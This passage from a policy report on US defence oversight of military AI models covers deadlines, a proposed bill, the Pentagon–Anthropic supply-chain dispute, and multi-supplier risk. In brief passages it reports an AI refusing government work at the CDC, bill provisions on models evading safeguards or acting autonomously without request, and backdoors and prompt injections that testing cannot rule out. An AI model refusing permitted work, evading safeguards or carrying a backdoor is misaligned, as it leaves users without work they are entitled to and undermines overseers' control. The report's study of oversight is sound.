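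Section 1533 requires a team to be in place by June 2026 to assess and oversee the models themselves, and a common framework for those assessments by June 2027.

| Requirement | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512: security policy | 16 June 2026 | Overdue, unless the department adopted it without publishing it |
| Section 1512: report to Congress | 31 August 2026 | No public version |
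| Section 1513: progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | No public version |
| Section 1513: framework and contractor rules | No fixed date | No public version |
| Section 1533: assessment team | June 2026 | No public confirmation |
| Section 1533: assessment framework | June 2027 | Not yet due |

The department may have met some of its deadlines without publishing the documents. The act requires it to send the report and the update to congressional committees, which may have received them privately. A security policy might also be partly classified, but contractors need to see the rules to prepare for them.

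The lack of a deadline in Section 1513 may matter most. The department published the first version of CMMC in January 2020 and took almost six years to start putting it into contracts. If the AI rules took half as long, they would start appearing in contracts at the end of 2028, after suppliers had replaced today's models several times.

### Bills before Congress in late 2026

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill to get information about AI suppliers to the US Department of Defense faster. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, described in Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the department who can access their model weights, what security they use, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or taken unrequested autonomous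 actions. The companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

Under a bill that was only a proposal in October, a company would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. Both periods would start only when the company discovers the problem. If an intruder stayed hidden for 300 days, as Volt Typhoon once did, the department would hear about it on about day 303. The bill would still be an improvement, since suppliers' disclosures now depend largely on individual contracts. But it would also gather the security details of every large supplier in one place, creating an attractive target.

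The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 is much further along. By mid-October the full House had passed a version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still a bill in the text dated 8 December, includes a pilot programme for tools that automatically check the security of the data AI systems use. It would also create regional test hubs and change an alternative testing route for some weapons programmes. The pilot could help the department find data that too many people can open, but it is a much smaller step than the contractor rules Congress ordered a year earlier.

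### The dispute with Anthropic

These procedures help a department judge whether a model is secure, but they are less useful when the department and its supplier disagree about what the model may be used for. In autumn 2025 the US defence department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

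In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include a clause allowing any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, the first time the department had given an American company that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

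The department mainly argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might interfere during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive mission abroad, and that the company had expected the department to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the department in court, makes a similar argument. Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty that arises when a mission-critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

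Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch. Its limits were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce, and it couldn't see what the department asked the model. It also told the department that it had no objection to Claude's use in the mission, and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The clearest known case of Claude refusing government work involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

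### Two courts and two definitions

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had backed away from its claim about a back door and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about draft contract language, saying, "I think we are very close here."

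The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 act to cover manipulation by anyone. Its test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

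Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the act was meant for deceptive and subversive conduct, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, raises a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the ruling could turn a security law into a way to force terms on suppliers. CCIA had backed Anthropic in court, and its members would benefit from a narrower reading of the act.

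The most useful technical point in the case concerns updates. Lin relied on a deployed model being static. The majority in Washington answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both are right, because a supplier can't change the weights inside a classified network, but a department that wants to keep up has to accept new weights every few months. Katsas said at the hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different" from today's, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

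The department could test each new version, and Lin noted that it hadn't explained why testing would be insufficient. It could have pointed out that testing can't rule out a well-designed backdoor. But that is equally true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it supports stricter checks on every supplier and doesn't explain why the department should exclude Anthropic in particular.

The designation's limits also fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that under the law at issue in California, contractors could still use Claude to write software for national security systems. A saboteur could do a lot of damage through that software. The concession makes more sense if the department mainly wanted control over how it uses a model in operations.

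The appeals ruling leaves one designation in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse argued that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

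### Moving to several suppliers

In early March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Replacing the models took more than six months under pressure from the top of the government, even though the department chose the timing and Anthropic's models kept working in the meantime. A supplier's sudden failure during a war would be harder to manage.

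Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". The main benefit of having several suppliers is that no single company's bankruptcy, security breach or change of policy can stop everything. The government can also cause an outage, as the Commerce Department did with its June order to Anthropic. Competition may also improve the tools. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had an interest in the migration looking like a success.

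More suppliers also means more places to attack. Suppose each one has a 5% chance per year of a serious compromise, independent of the others. With one supplier, the department has a 5% chance of losing confidence in its only model. With eight, the chance that all fail in the same year is negligible, but the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off. Using more suppliers protects the availability of AI as a whole, but it also makes it more likely that an intruder gets into some part of it, because each supplier has its own copies of the weights, administrators and update channel.

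The department also has to test them all. If eight suppliers each released a new version every three months, it would have to evaluate 32 versions a year, or one about every 11 days. It might be less work to keep two or three models ready for each critical task and practise switching between them. A backup is of little use unless the department has already tried it with Maven's data and instructions.

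Using several suppliers helps less if they share a weakness. They may rent the same data centres, buy chips from the same company or hire the same labelling firm. Prompt injections that defeat the most resistant model often defeat the others too. Several models can still check one another's summaries, and a disagreement gives staff a reason to read the original reports. But agreement doesn't prove that the reports were honest.

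### Britain and NATO

Since 2023 the British Ministry of Defence has been replacing formal, one-off security accreditation with an approach it calls Secure by Design, under which the senior person responsible for a programme also owns its cyber risk for as long as the system is in use. The ministry's AI rules, JSP 936, published in November 2024, add required safety, legal and ethical checks throughout a system's life. Each major defence organisation must also name a senior officer responsible for AI.

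The British approach suits models better in one respect, because the person in charge can't rely on an old certificate after the model or its task has changed. But that person is usually under pressure to deliver the programme on time. An American authorizing official normally sits outside the project team and may find it easier to refuse approval. Neither arrangement works well if the person deciding has no specialists who can test a model.

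NATO depends on its members for most testing. In 2021 they agreed on six principles for responsible military AI, including reliability and traceability, and in 2022 they set up a review board to turn the principles into practical standards. In its revised strategy of July 2024, the alliance still planned to build a shared network for testing AI. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, before any such network was in place and about six months after setting out what it needed. Allied headquarters may therefore benefit from American testing but also inherit its gaps. They could also be affected by the next dispute between the US government and a model's supplier.

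### Speed and assurance

Critics think the American military has deployed models faster than it has learned to check them. Gillibrand told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was moving towards very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The timing gives that criticism some support. The department signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks in May 2026, a month before the deadline for setting up the Section 1533 assessment team and 13 months before the deadline for the team's framework. A year earlier, Hegseth had cut the staff of the office that oversees the operational testing of weapons by about half.

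Officials reply that delay is dangerous too. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment (models not fully behaving as intended). He also aimed to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release. If an opponent's staff can plan an operation in an hour with AI, a headquarters that takes a day may lose however secure its model is. Older models can also be less secure, since newer ones often resist prompt injection better.

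Slow approval can also push staff towards unapproved tools. One official told DefenseScoop that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account, mainly because GenAI.mil didn't allow agents or a connection to email. The official didn't describe taking sensitive work home, but a twelvefold difference is a strong temptation, and it helps explain why Congress asked for a review of unauthorised AI.

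Fast approval is much easier to justify for some uses than for others. If a chatbot on an unclassified network drafts a bad travel policy, someone can correct it the next day, so a 30-day approval seems reasonable. When a model helps choose targets, a mistake may be irreversible, and an enemy has a strong incentive to cause one. Thirty days is enough to run a large set of prepared tests, but probably not to arrange field trials in which a red team attacks the whole system. The department could release a new model quickly for office work and keep the previous version in Maven until those trials were complete. Commanders would then use a slightly older model for a few months, which is a small drawback if that model has been tested against a capable opponent. For most models now in use, there is little public evidence that either the new or the previous version has been tested this way.
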